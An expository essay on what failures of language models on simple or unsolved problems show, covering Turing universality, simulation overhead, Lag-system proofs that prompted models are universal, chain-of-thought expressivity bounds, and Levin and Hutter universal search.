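# Universal and efficiently universal problem solvers, and what failure on a simple unsolved problem shows

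## What a failure on one problem can mean

A computing system is universal if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any other machine can. Ordinary computers are universal until they run out of memory, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are universal under suitable conditions. Universality doesn't limit the resources a computation may need, so one universal system may take a century to do a calculation that another finishes in a second. When a universal system fails to solve a problem within a fixed budget of time, computation or money, the failure alone doesn't show whether the system could have solved it with a larger budget. The choice of problem also makes failure harder to interpret, because people often test a system on problems that earlier systems failed or that look easy, and such problems aren't a fair sample of what the system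 can do.

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum essay, collects several failures of this kind. GPT-4 and other models of the time could write decent code and answer many mathematical and scientific questions, and most people thought they could reason generally. Yet they did badly at rearranging stacks of coloured blocks, at scheduling meetings between people with limited free time, and at ARC, a set of visual puzzles that smart people find reasonably easy. Larger models did better with the blocks, but even the largest solved almost none of the block puzzles when researchers replaced the ordinary words with odd ones. The essay's author thought language models might be fundamentally incapable of fully general reasoning. A few months later, the author added that OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering, had done much better on both versions of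 the block puzzles. The author now leaned significantly towards thinking that language models can reason generally.

Four quite different things could lie behind the early scores.

The models may have been unable to compute the answer with any amount of time, memory or attempts. This is a much stronger claim than a handful of failures can support, because they test only the amounts that somebody tried.

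Or they may have been able to compute the answer, but not within the budget. The essay relays a suggestion by two AI researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, that the trouble was unreliability, since a model that gets 5% of its steps wrong will usually fail a 15-step task. Its chance of getting every step right is 0.95^15, or about 46%. But such a model can still solve the task. If its tries fail independently and someone can check the results, three tries give about an 85% chance of at least one correct answer.

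The problem may also have been harder than it looked. In one disguised version of the block puzzle, an object could "feast" another object, and in the most heavily disguised version, random strings of letters and digits replaced the words. The essay's author remarks that a person would also find that version nearly incomprehensible. Someone who hears only that a model cannot stack blocks will picture a much easier task. The essay's author compares the puzzle to seven-dimensional noughts and crosses, which has short rules but which almost nobody could play in their head.

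Finally, the problem or its marking may have been faulty. A reader of the essay checked the scheduling problems and found a meeting task whose official solution relied on a ten-minute journey the text never mentioned. The solution also left out one of the people the solver had to meet. Another task asked for a 14-day trip with stays of 5, 4 and 7 days in three cities. Those stays add up to 16 days, so the trip works only if some days count for two cities. The essay's author then added a warning to the scheduling evidence.

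More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and a later success does not always show which ones were. The o1-preview result is strong evidence against the idea that language models as a class cannot solve the block puzzle. It does not explain why the older models failed, because o1-preview differed from them both in its training and in how much it wrote before answering.

### What a machine can compute in principle

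"Unable to compute the answer at all" has an exact meaning, which comes from Turing (1936), *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. Turing modeled a person calculating on paper as a simple machine. A Turing machine has a finite number of states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Its state and the scanned symbol together determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing's first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end on alternate squares by cycling through four states. In the first it writes 0 and moves right, in the second it moves right again, in the third it writes 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right again.

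A table of such rules is a finite piece of text, so Turing could turn it into a code. The table for the 0-and-1 machine becomes a 47-digit number. He then gave the rules for a universal machine, which reads the coded table of any other machine from its tape and computes the same sequence as that machine would. A new task therefore requires only a new description on the tape, not new hardware, and modern computers work on the same principle.

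The usual account of what a universal machine can compute is the Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, who reached equivalent conclusions independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives a common form of it, that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. A method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, finishes in finitely many steps, and requires no insight from a person following it with pencil and paper. The thesis links this informal idea to a precise one, and Turing thought that every argument for it rested on intuition, though some later logicians have argued that it can be proved. The main evidence for it is that several very different definitions of computation turned out to cover exactly the same functions.

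There are functions that no Turing machine can compute. The standard example takes the number of a Turing machine and returns 1 if that machine eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever. Every Turing machine fails to give the right value for at least one number. Uncomputability applies only to infinite families of questions, so it cannot explain a failure on a single yes-or-no question. For any such question, either the machine that just prints "yes" or the machine that just prints "no" is correct. To show that a given system could never answer a given question, a critic has to identify a limitation of that system, such as a memory too small to hold the working.

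A universal Turing machine has unlimited tape, but real computers have limited memory, which engineers can extend but not indefinitely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes. Usage of the term "universal" also varies. *Turing-Complete vs Turing-Universal*, a forum post, distinguishes a machine that can be programmed to imitate any Turing machine exactly from a formalism that can only simulate every computable function, though its author concedes that the distinction is not standard. Both properties concern what is possible given unlimited time, whereas a failed test always has a time limit.

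The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the truth-table test as an example of an effective method. The test decides whether a formula of elementary logic is true whatever the truth or falsehood of its parts, by checking every combination. It never fails in principle, but a formula with 20 parts needs a table of about a million rows, and the encyclopedia calls the method unworkable in practice for formulas with more than a few parts.

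### Language models and the problems people set them

A language model takes a string of text and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. To generate text, it draws a symbol according to those probabilities, adds it to the string, and repeats the process with the longer string. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, give this definition and show that a Google model from that year can simulate a universal Turing machine when the procedure is modified.

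What a model writes before its answer can greatly affect whether the answer is right. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models a few worked examples that included the intermediate steps, so that the models wrote out their own steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems, from 16% to 47%, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the technique as standard since then. Prompting doesn't change the model, so the same model solved a net 31 more problems in every hundred, and a tester who had asked only for bare answers would have concluded that it couldn't solve them.

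Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, note that for a given model and given hardware, the computation spent on a task is roughly proportional to the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the chain of thought. Limiting the length of the text therefore limits the computation, whether or not the tester realizes it.

GSM8K and ARC are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, or with a rule for checking answers, on which people compare systems by the share they get right. An open problem has no accepted solution yet, so a claimed solution has to be checked without an answer key. For some problems, open or not, a program can do this, for example by confirming that a formal proof follows the rules or that code passes its tests. Achille and Soatto point out that blind search will eventually solve any problem of this type that has a solution,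 but in a time that grows exponentially with the length of the solution. They conclude that the real difficulty is efficiency.

### The list sorter

*Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality*, another forum post of 2024, illustrates the difference between universal and efficient. It describes an alternate Earth where investors are excited about "Large List Manipulators", machines that put lists in order. The machines use insertion sort, which takes each item in turn and slides it past the items already in order until it fits, as many people do with a hand of cards. A Scaler claims that the machines can sort lists of any size. A Sceptic answers that they will never manage a million items, learns that they already have, and moves the limit to a billion.

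We can tell that the Sceptic is wrong without an experiment, because nothing in insertion sort depends on the length of the list. Given enough memory and time, it will sort a list of any length the Sceptic names.

Insertion sort moves each new item past about half of the items already in place, which takes roughly n²/4 steps for a list of n items. Quicksort, the alternative in the post, splits the list into smaller and larger items, then splits each part in the same way. A billion items need about 30 rounds of halving, and each round handles every item once, so the total is on the order of n log₂ n steps. At a billion steps a second, the running times compare as follows:

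| Items in the list | Insertion sort, n²/4 steps | n log₂ n steps |
|---|---|---|
| One million | 2.5 × 10¹¹, about 4 minutes | 2 × 10⁷, a fiftieth of a second |
| One billion | 2.5 × 10¹⁷, about 8 years | 3 × 10¹⁰, half a minute |
| One trillion | 2.5 × 10²³, about 8 million years | 4 × 10¹³, about 11 hours |

The Sceptic is wrong to say that the machine cannot sort a billion items. A true objection, and a more useful one for an investor, is that nobody will pay for eight years of machine time when another method needs half a minute. The Scaler's evidence is sound as far as it goes. In the story, the length of list a machine can handle has grown steadily as the square root of the computation spent, so a trillion times more computation allowed a list only a million times longer.

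Insertion sort is universal for sorting but inefficient. A system would be efficiently universal for computation in general if it could do any computation with at most some stated factor more time or memory than a machine built for the task. The term has no settled definition, and how strict it is depends on the factor. Achille and Soatto write of a "universally efficient solver" and ask whether one could handle any unseen task nearly as fast as the best specialist. In 2003 the computer scientist Andrew Yao, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, formulated a much looser standard, under which a Turing machine can match any hardware if its running time may grow by some fixed power. Even squaring the number of steps would turn the half-minute sort into a job of nearly 30,000 years.

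The analogy with sorting is limited, as its author partly acknowledges. Anyone can count the steps in sorting, but no such count exists for language models or reasoning at large. The post's claim about them rests on an argument about how they might work: a system that memorises answers needs more capacity as tasks grow more varied, while a system with a good learning procedure does not. On this view, the Sceptic's more believable position is that language models memorise too much and so waste resources. How much they waste is an empirical question. One reader of the post objected that nobody needs the most efficient method, only one that outperforms people at an affordable price. That seems right, and it shifts the question from whether a system is inefficient to whether its inefficiency matters at the available budget.

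### Two readings of "the simplest unsolved problem"

A natural way to test a system that its makers call general is to give it the "simplest unsolved problem". That phrase can mean two things, and a failure means something different in each case.

A "simple unsolved problem" can mean the simplest-looking problem that no person has solved. Until the 1990s, Fermat's last theorem was a good candidate. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A schoolchild can understand the statement, but mathematicians failed to prove it for more than three centuries, until Andrew Wiles found a proof well over a hundred pages long. Its apparent difficulty (how hard it looked before anyone had solved it) was a poor guide to its true difficulty (the work that a solution takes). No mathematician had proved it by 1980, so a system's failure to prove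 it then could not have shown that the system reasoned worse than people do.

The phrase can also mean the simplest problem that no model has yet solved, which people may find trivial. Suppose ten models attempt a hundred problems, and a tester removes every problem that at least one of them solved and keeps the simplest of the rest. All ten models fail on that problem because the tester selected it that way, and they would fail on it whether they had solved five of the hundred or ninety-five. "No current model can solve this" is then true by definition, so reporting it as a finding adds nothing. How much this kind of selection distorts a real test depends on how its makers chose the problems.

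The list-sorter post opens with a caricature of a debate that relies on this second meaning. A sceptic says language models will never solve Task X, hears that they have, and replies that they will really never solve Task Y. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* describes the same pattern in real commentary, in which people say models can't do something and the next version promptly does it. As long as models fail at something, the sceptic can name a Task Y. Task Y starts to provide evidence when someone tries it on a model whose results weren't used to choose it, or gives one of the old models a larger budget.

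## Can the system compute the answer, and in how many steps?

A larger budget helps only a system that can compute the answer at all. Researchers have proved that a few language models can do this, though under conditions that no ordinary chatbot meets.

The main obstacle to such a proof is memory. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a deterministic language model on its own is therefore equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible configurations and no other memory. Such a machine cannot check whether the brackets match in formulas of any length. Schuurmans therefore connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, to an external memory. A small program fetched each prompt from the memory, passed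 it to the model, and stored the values assigned in the model's reply. This let the model simulate a universal Turing machine, but the program did some of the computing because it had to parse the replies. Schuurmans and colleagues call this a weakness in their 2024 paper, where they use the text itself as the memory instead.

### Text generation as a Lag system

Their proof uses the Lag system, a model of computation that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system has a string of symbols and a finite list of rules, each pairing a pattern of N symbols with an output. At every step, the system finds the rule whose pattern matches the first N symbols of the string, appends that rule's output to the end, and deletes the first symbol. It halts when no rule matches or when it produces a special halting symbol. For example, with N = 2 and the rules aa → b, ab → a and bb → a, the string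 aab becomes abb, then bba, then baa, and the system halts because no rule matches ba.

A language model likewise appends its output to the text it reads, one token at a time. The two procedures differ when the text is longer than the window, because the model's window usually stays on the most recent tokens and the model loses the beginning of the text. Schuurmans and colleagues instead start the window at the front of the text and append each new token at the far end. Every symbol then reaches the window eventually, and the text works as a queue. If the model always gives the same output for the same window contents, a very long list of Lag rules could describe its behaviour completely.

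If each step removes one symbol from the queue and adds one, the queue never grows, and the system can do no more than a Turing machine confined to the squares its input occupies. Such a machine is not universal. Schuurmans and colleagues therefore also let the model append two symbols in certain cases, so the memory can grow without limit.

### From a universal Turing machine to 2,027 rules

The starting point was U15,2, a universal Turing machine with only 15 states and two tape symbols, chosen to keep the list of rules short enough to check. A table of 30 entries defines its entire behaviour, and one of those entries makes it halt. When the machine is in state A and reads symbol 0, for example, it writes 0, moves right and enters state B.

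The Lag system stores the tape of this machine in its string. Each symbol of the string has three parts: the content of one tape square, the state of the Turing machine (blank except at the square it is scanning), and a control mark. Each rule reads the first two symbols (N = 2) and adds an updated copy of the first to the end of the string. Information can therefore pass from a square only to its left-hand neighbour.

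This lets the system move left in few steps. When the left-hand neighbour comes to the front, the rule copies the state onto it, and the whole move takes 2n steps on a string of n symbols. To move right, the information has to travel around the whole queue. A fast mark circulates through the queue and pushes a slow mark back by one place on each circuit, until the slow mark reaches the square just to the right of the starting point. The authors compare the two marks to the second and minute hands of a clock. The move takes n(n−1)² + 3n steps. With a string of 1,000 symbols, moving left takes 2,000 steps and moving right takes about a billion.

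The finished Lag system has 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, and only 16 rules append two symbols. To show that a real model could run it, Schuurmans and colleagues wrote a prompt for gemini-1.5-pro-001 containing all the rules. For each rule, they added two symbols to the prompt and compared the reply with the correct output. They set the model to always choose its most probable token and fixed its random seeds, so that the same prompt would always produce the same reply. The model got all 2,027 right. Since each step depends only on the prompt and two symbols, those checks cover every step of every run, however long.

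In the proof, Gemini only has to find the right row in a table supplied by the prompt, while a loop outside the model stores the string and moves the window. The loop makes no decisions, but it provides the unlimited memory without which the model would again be a finite automaton. The same paper shows that a 4-gram model, which is a table that gives the next symbol from the previous three and is much older than neural language models, can also simulate any Turing machine when it generates text in the same way.

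### Universality before training

Schuurmans and colleagues ended their 2024 paper with a conjecture they called extreme, that a language model is almost certainly universal before any training, when its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are still random. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) tested this in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, using a shorter Lag system of 1,857 rules over 249 symbols.

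They first repeated the result for trained models. A Gemini version they had used was no longer available for outsiders to check, so they switched to Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, whose weights Meta has published. An automated search found a suitable prompt, using the rules the model had got wrong as feedback. With the final prompt, the model executed all 1,857 rules correctly.

An untrained network cannot follow written instructions, so the experiments on random models replaced the prompt with two trained networks. An encoder turned each Lag symbol into a list of numbers, and a decoder turned such lists back into symbols. The random network between them stayed frozen. The experiments covered three small architectures, including one based on attention, the mechanism in today's language models, with 30 random initialisations. Once the lists were 64 numbers long, every run produced a code under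 which the frozen network executed all the rules. Training was limited to 20,000 rounds, and some runs succeeded after about 1,000.

For each network that passed, the check is as complete as it was for Gemini. For random networks in general, the evidence comes from a sample of small ones, which supports the 2024 conjecture without proving it. The encoder handles one symbol at a time, while a rule depends on two, so the frozen network must combine them. But the training chose the code so that this network would combine them correctly, so much of the information about the 1,857 rules must be in the code. The system shown to be universal is therefore a random network together with a code fitted to it.

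Even so, training cannot be what makes a model universal if the model was already universal before training. Lewandowski and colleagues say that training improves "programmability", meaning how easily a person can find a prompt that produces the desired behaviour. A person can prompt a trained model in English but needs a special code to prompt a randomly initialised one. Knowing that both are universal does not help us tell them apart or predict which problems either will solve in an afternoon.

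### Are failures just failures of prompting?

Other researchers have reported that language models fail at planning, at logical and mathematical reasoning, and at correcting their own mistakes. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that nobody can properly attribute these failures to inherent computational limits, because a universal system has a prompt for every computable behaviour. In their view, a failure shows only that the tester has not found the right prompt.

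This is a good reply to anyone who says that no amount of time or memory would be enough. But it doesn't explain the failures, because it applies equally well to the random networks, and nobody would blame the wording of the question if a random network could not multiply two numbers. The procedures also differ, since the proofs concern a model inside a loop with unlimited memory, while the reported failures mostly come from models that generated text in the ordinary way, up to some limit.

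The argument also leaves out the work of finding the prompt. To make the Lag system do a new task, someone must write a program for the task and translate it into a starting string for U15,2. For stacking blocks this would be tedious but possible, since people know algorithms for it. When nobody knows how to solve the problem, whoever looks for the program has to do the research that the system was supposed to do. For any single question with a short answer, a suitable prompt trivially exists, namely the answer with an instruction to repeat it. The existence of a prompt is therefore almost no evidence of the model's ability. Lewandowski and colleagues concede that long prompts with little structure are hard to find, and that computational complexity limits what people can get a model to do in practice. I would not call these qualifications minor, because they cover most of what a tester wants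 to know.

Running the prompt is also slow. On a string of 1,000 symbols, a single move to the right takes about a billion calls to the model, and each call produces at least two tokens, because a pair of tokens represents each Lag symbol. At a hundred tokens a second, that one move would take more than seven months. U15,2 also needs many moves to imitate a single move of another machine.

### Simulation overhead

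Simulation overhead is the number of extra steps one machine needs to imitate another. Suppose the original machine takes t steps. If the overhead is a constant factor, the imitation takes at most some fixed multiple of t, such as 10t. If it is polynomial, the imitation takes at most roughly t raised to some fixed power, such as t² or t⁶. If it is exponential, the number of steps grows like 2ᵗ, doubling with each additional step of the original. Researchers who study small universal machines call a machine "efficiently universal" if its overhead is polynomial, though the term can also refer to a stricter standard.

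The history of tag systems, which the logician Emil Post invented in the 1920s, shows how far apart proofs of universality and proofs of efficiency can be. A 2-tag system reads the first symbol of a string, appends the string given by its rule for that symbol, and deletes the first two symbols. With the rules a → bb and b → a, the string aab becomes bbb, then ba, then a, which is too short to continue. In the early 1960s John Cocke and Marvin Minsky proved that 2-tag systems can imitate any Turing machine. Minsky used this result to build a universal Turing machine with only seven states and four symbols, and others found more small machines by the same method.

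But the imitation was exponentially slow. Cocke and Minsky represented the tape on each side of the scanned square as a number in unary notation, so four squares containing 1011, which is eleven in binary, became eleven copies of a symbol. Each additional square doubled the possible length, so 30 squares could take up about a billion symbols. To read one square, the system had to go through the entire string to determine whether its length was odd or even.

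Neary and Woods (2011) explain in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* that this wasteful notation was used because a 2-tag system has no obvious way to locate a symbol by its position in the string. For about forty years, it was plausible that the smallest universal machines had to be exponentially slower because of their size.

Woods and Neary (2006), in *On the time complexity of 2-tag systems and small universal Turing machines*, found a way around the problem. Their 2-tag system keeps the tape in binary and finds the symbol it needs by elimination. It passes through the string repeatedly, each time marking every second symbol still unmarked, until only one is left. A counter built into the string, which the system halves on each pass, determines when it stops. Each search takes on the order of l log l steps for a string of length l. This method lets a 2-tag system simulate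 t steps of a Turing machine in time proportional to at most t⁴(log t)². For the machines of Minsky and his successors, the proof gave a bound of t⁸(log t)⁴, which later work reduced to t⁴(log t)².

Rule 110 is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and all other cells stay the same. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, but his proof went through 2-tag systems and inherited their exponential slowdown. In *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009), Cook recalls that people originally assumed the simulation needed exponential time, and calls Neary and Woods's improvement surprising. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) gives the improved bound as t³ log t. Cook's proof also assumes a starting row in which one pattern repeats forever to the left of the input and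 another to the right. Researchers call a machine that needs such a background weakly universal.

The table below applies these bounds to a computation of 1,000 steps. The bounds leave out constant factors, so the times are only rough.

| System | Bound on the time to imitate t steps | 1,000 steps, at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| Small machines that imitate Turing machines directly | t² | a thousandth of a second |
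| Rule 110 | t³ log t | 10 seconds |
| 2-tag systems | t⁴(log t)² | 28 hours |
| U15,2 and related machines | t⁶ | 32 years |
| Minsky's machine and its successors, 2006 bound | t⁸(log t)⁴ | 300 billion years |
| An exponentially slow machine | 2ᵗ | more than 10²⁸⁴ years |

As with the sorting job, a polynomial bound can still be far beyond any budget. But the bound for Minsky's machine fell from exponential to 300 billion years and then to 28 hours, without any change to its table of rules, because researchers found better ways of encoding problems for it. Neary and Woods mention a nine-neuron network by Siegelmann and Margenstern, who had warned that their proof established only universality because tag systems were so slow. After 2006, the same network was efficiently universal.

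The figures for language models need the same caution. U15,2 takes up to about t⁶ steps to imitate t steps of another machine, and according to Neary and Woods the length of tape it uses is at most about the square root of its running time, or t³. Each move to the right takes the Lag system about the cube of the tape length in steps, or t⁹. Multiplying t⁶ by t⁹ gives at most about t¹⁵ calls to Gemini, or 10⁴⁵ for a computation of 1,000 steps. This is polynomial, so prompted Gemini is efficiently universal in the loose sense. But the number describes one construction, which was built so that it could be checked. A better construction could be enormously faster, so the number does not show that the system itself is slow.

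### Overhead that does not grow

Dewey (2014), in *Additively efficient universal computers*, proposes a much stricter standard. A universal computer u is additively efficient if, for every other computer i in the same setting, there are a program p and a constant c such that, for every input x on which i gives a result, u gives the same result and

T(u, px) ≤ T(i, x) + c.

Here T measures the resources a computation uses, such as the number of steps, and px is the program followed by the input. The constant c can depend on i, the computer that u imitates, but not on the input. So imitating i adds at most c to T, whether i runs for ten steps or a billion.

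The idea behind this comes from the physicist David Deutsch. If a computer could build any other machine, it could begin by building a copy of i, give the copy the input, and let it run. It would have to build the copy only once. Dewey turns the idea into a theorem with two conditions. A whole computation must use no more of a resource than its parts use in total, and the computer must be able to build the other machine and pass it the input using an amount of that resource that doesn't depend on the input. Running time can satisfy both conditions. Memory multiplied by the time it is in use fails the second, because a longer input takes up more memory throughout the construction.

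Dewey also constructs an example by adding 21 states and one symbol to Minsky's Turing machine. A short program on this machine writes any other program onto the tape and starts it, and the new program then runs at its normal speed. This is much like loading software onto a laptop, and in both cases the guarantee covers only programs for that one machine. Dewey says that no present-day computer is additively efficient when compared with different kinds of hardware. He gives plausibility arguments, but no proof, that such computers are physically possible, and his case depends on a future machine that could build anything humans could ever build.

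Even an additively efficient system could fail a fair test. Suppose it needed a year to build a special chip, which then solved the problem in one second. Over thousands of problems the year might hardly matter, but in a one-day test the system would fail every time. Dewey's definition also has the same gap as the argument about prompts, because it requires only that the program p exists, and someone still has to find p.

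### How many steps of thought a problem needs

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A transformer can therefore do only a limited number of operations one after another before it must produce its next token. A longer chain of thought gives it more of them. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer can compute when the length of the chain depends on n, the length of the input:

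- With no chain at all, some simple problems are out of reach, if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold. One is to decide whether a path connects two points in a network.
- With a chain whose length grows like log n, the transformer can do only slightly more.
- With a chain proportional to n, it can imitate any finite automaton.
- With chains of polynomial length, it can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

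These transformers are far more efficient than the Lag system because they can simulate a Turing machine using about one token per step. Attention lets the network look up what it last wrote for a given square, wherever that is in the text, instead of waiting for the square to come round in a queue.

The saving depends on several assumptions. The whole input and chain must fit in the context window. The precision of the numbers inside the network must grow as the text gets longer, though only in proportion to the logarithm of its length. Some of the results also slightly modify the standard component that rescales numbers between layers. The proofs show that suitable weights exist but don't show that training would find them. Schuurmans and colleagues raise this last objection to the whole line of work and note that none of these results apply to existing trained models.

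Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved a similar result for prompting. They designed a single transformer of fixed size that can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. To imitate t steps of a Turing machine, it needs a chain of thought of about t log t tokens, or roughly 10,000 tokens for 1,000 steps. The Lag construction has a bound of 10⁴⁵ calls for the same job. But Qiu and colleagues chose their transformer's weights for this purpose, while Schuurmans and colleagues used an existing commercial model. Where the overhead of a typical trained model lies between these two results is an open question.

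Each of these bounds gives a number of steps that is enough. To show that a system failed because its budget was too small, a critic needs a lower bound, a proof that no smaller number of steps is enough. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved several in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. One is for parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of n zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The chain of thought has to grow in proportion to n, so a limit of a few hundred tokens will be too low for a long enough string. The proof covers a simplified transformer in which each attention unit selects a single earlier position. Real models blend information from many positions, so the bound may not hold for them.

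Rule 110 suggests a more general kind of lower bound. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that, because Rule 110 is universal, nobody can find the state of a cell many rows down without working through every row in order. That claim is somewhat stronger than what researchers have proved, and universality alone would not prove it. Neary and Woods report a result, which depends on their efficient simulation, that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. This means that a very fast parallel method for predicting it would yield one for every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Here "very fast" means in a number of steps that grows only like a power of log t, with a polynomial amount of hardware. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If they are right, there could still be modest shortcuts, such as halving the number of steps, but no way to skip nearly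 all of them.

Extra hardware therefore cannot always make up for a short answer from a language model. Suppose a tester gives a model the starting row of Rule 110 and asks for the state of one cell after 1,000 steps, in a single word. The model must compute the answer within its fixed number of layers. If the common belief about parallel computation is right, then under the same assumption about precision, no transformer of fixed depth can answer such questions correctly for every starting row and number of steps. The same model might succeed if the tester let it write out the rows one after another.

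## How long does a universal solver take to find an unknown solution?

The step counts for Lag systems, Rule 110 and small Turing machines cover only running a program that somebody has already written. For an unsolved problem, a solver must first find the program, which can take vastly longer than running it. A machine that does a billion steps a second finishes a 1,000-step program in a millionth of a second, but its blind search for that program may take thousands of years.

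The simplest universal solver for checkable problems is blind search, which checks every possible answer one by one, shortest first. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible answers. At a billion checks a second, checking every answer of a given length takes about 18 minutes for 40 bits, 37 years for 60 bits, and 40 trillion years for 100 bits.

The length of the answer can also be a poor guide to difficulty. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. No computer could find it by listing sequences of moves. Yet a few lines of code can generate the solution for any number of disks by moving all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moving the largest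 to its destination, and then moving the others on top of it. A solver that searches for programs could therefore find solutions that are out of reach for one that searches for the moves directly.

### Levin's universal search

Some programs run forever, and no general test can identify them, so a solver that searches for programs by running each one to the end before starting the next would eventually get stuck. The computer scientist Leonid Levin stated in a two-page paper of 1973 that an optimal search method exists for problems whose solutions are easy to check. *The New AI*, a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a simple procedure, possibly the one Levin had in mind, that runs all programs side by side at different speeds.

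The short guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea with only two programs. Someone who doesn't know which of two methods is faster can run both at half speed, and will never wait more than twice as long as the better one needs. With infinitely many programs equal shares are impossible, so the shares have to shrink. The procedure works as follows:

1. Write every program as a string of bits.
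2. Give a program of l bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, so that each extra bit halves its share.
3. Whenever a program produces an output, check whether that output solves the problem.
4. Stop at the first output that passes.

The shares must not add up to more than the whole. A programming language can guarantee this if no program in it is the beginning of another. For example, the four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 get shares of a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth. The checking is necessary because an arbitrary program may output anything, as Hutter (2002) points out in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*.

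The time limit follows from each program's share of the steps. Suppose a program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It gets one step in every 2ˡ, so it finishes by the time the whole search has taken 2ˡ × t steps. The search stops then, or earlier if another program solves the problem first.

An ordinary computer can imitate the parallel search in rounds. It sets a total T, runs each program in turn for at most T × 2⁻ˡ steps, then doubles T and starts again. Starting again only about doubles the total time, because each round is as long as all the earlier ones together. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives Ray Solomonoff's analysis, in which searching in rounds raises the multiplier from 2ˡ to 2ˡ⁺¹.

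For a program that needs 1,000 steps, at a billion steps a second, the simpler bound of 2ˡ × t gives these times:

| Length of the program | Steps in the search | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 36,500 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³³ | 40 million billion years |

Sixty bits is less than eight characters of ordinary text. The times are upper limits. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) notes that the bound is rather loose because many programs stop before using their share of the time, but adds that no lower bound of this kind would hold for every universal machine.

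The search time depends far more on the program's length than on its speed. A program that is ten times slower takes ten times as long to find, but one that is ten bits longer takes about a thousand times as long. *Algorithmic Information Theory* combines length and speed in a single quantity, Kt, the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. A 40-bit program that takes 1,000 steps (about 2¹⁰) and a 20-bit program that takes a billion steps (about 2³⁰) both have a Kt of about 50, so the search reaches them after about the same time.

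### Why people call it optimal

The factor 2ˡ depends on the program, not on the size of the case. If the best program needs f(k) steps for a case of size k, the search needs at most a constant times f(k). Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when they compare methods, and by that convention no method is faster than Levin's search.

Sorting shows how little this can mean in practice. If a programmer could write quicksort in only 100 bits, Levin's search would sort n items within 2¹⁰⁰ × n log₂ n steps, not counting the time for checking. Insertion sort needs n²/4 steps, which grows faster, so the universal search is certain to be faster eventually, but only once the list has roughly 5 × 10³² items.

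Hutter discusses an even more extreme schedule, which gives the first program every second step, the second program every second step of those that remain, and so on, in the order 1213121412131215. Program number k gets one step in 2ᵏ. A 40-bit program could be around the trillionth in the list, so it would get one step in 2 to the power of a trillion. But Levin's search is also a program in the list. The simple schedule runs it at a fixed fraction of full speed, so it is only a constant factor slower than Levin's search. By the usual convention of ignoring constant factors, the two schedules are equally good. Hutter still recommends Levin's because constant factors matter in practice.

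In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber goes further and calls such methods academic exercises, since a constant above 2⁵⁰⁰ has no meaning in this universe. He quotes Levin himself as joking that only "math nerds" would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite. Five hundred bits is about 63 characters, less than a line of text.

### Hutter's algorithm

Levin's search spends nearly all its time on programs unrelated to the problem, whereas Hutter's algorithm spends most of its time on programs it has already proved correct. The user gives Hutter's algorithm a formal specification of the problem, which may be a slow program that solves it. The algorithm then runs three processes at once.

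- A proof search, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. It keeps every proof that some program meets the specification and stays within some time limit.
- A comparison process, also with 10%, works out what those time limits come to for the input at hand, and records the program with the lowest one.
- The remaining 80% goes to running the best program found so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on. Before each new attempt the algorithm switches to a better program if it has found one.

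Let p be any program that provably solves the problem, and let t(x) be its proven time limit for the input x. Hutter shows that his algorithm needs at most

5 × t(x) + d × (the time to compute t(x)) + c

steps, where d and c depend on p but not on x. The large factor in front of the running time has shrunk to 5, and *The New AI* reports that Hutter later reduced it to barely more than 1. Working out a time limit is usually quick compared with running the program, so for large inputs the first term is the one that counts.

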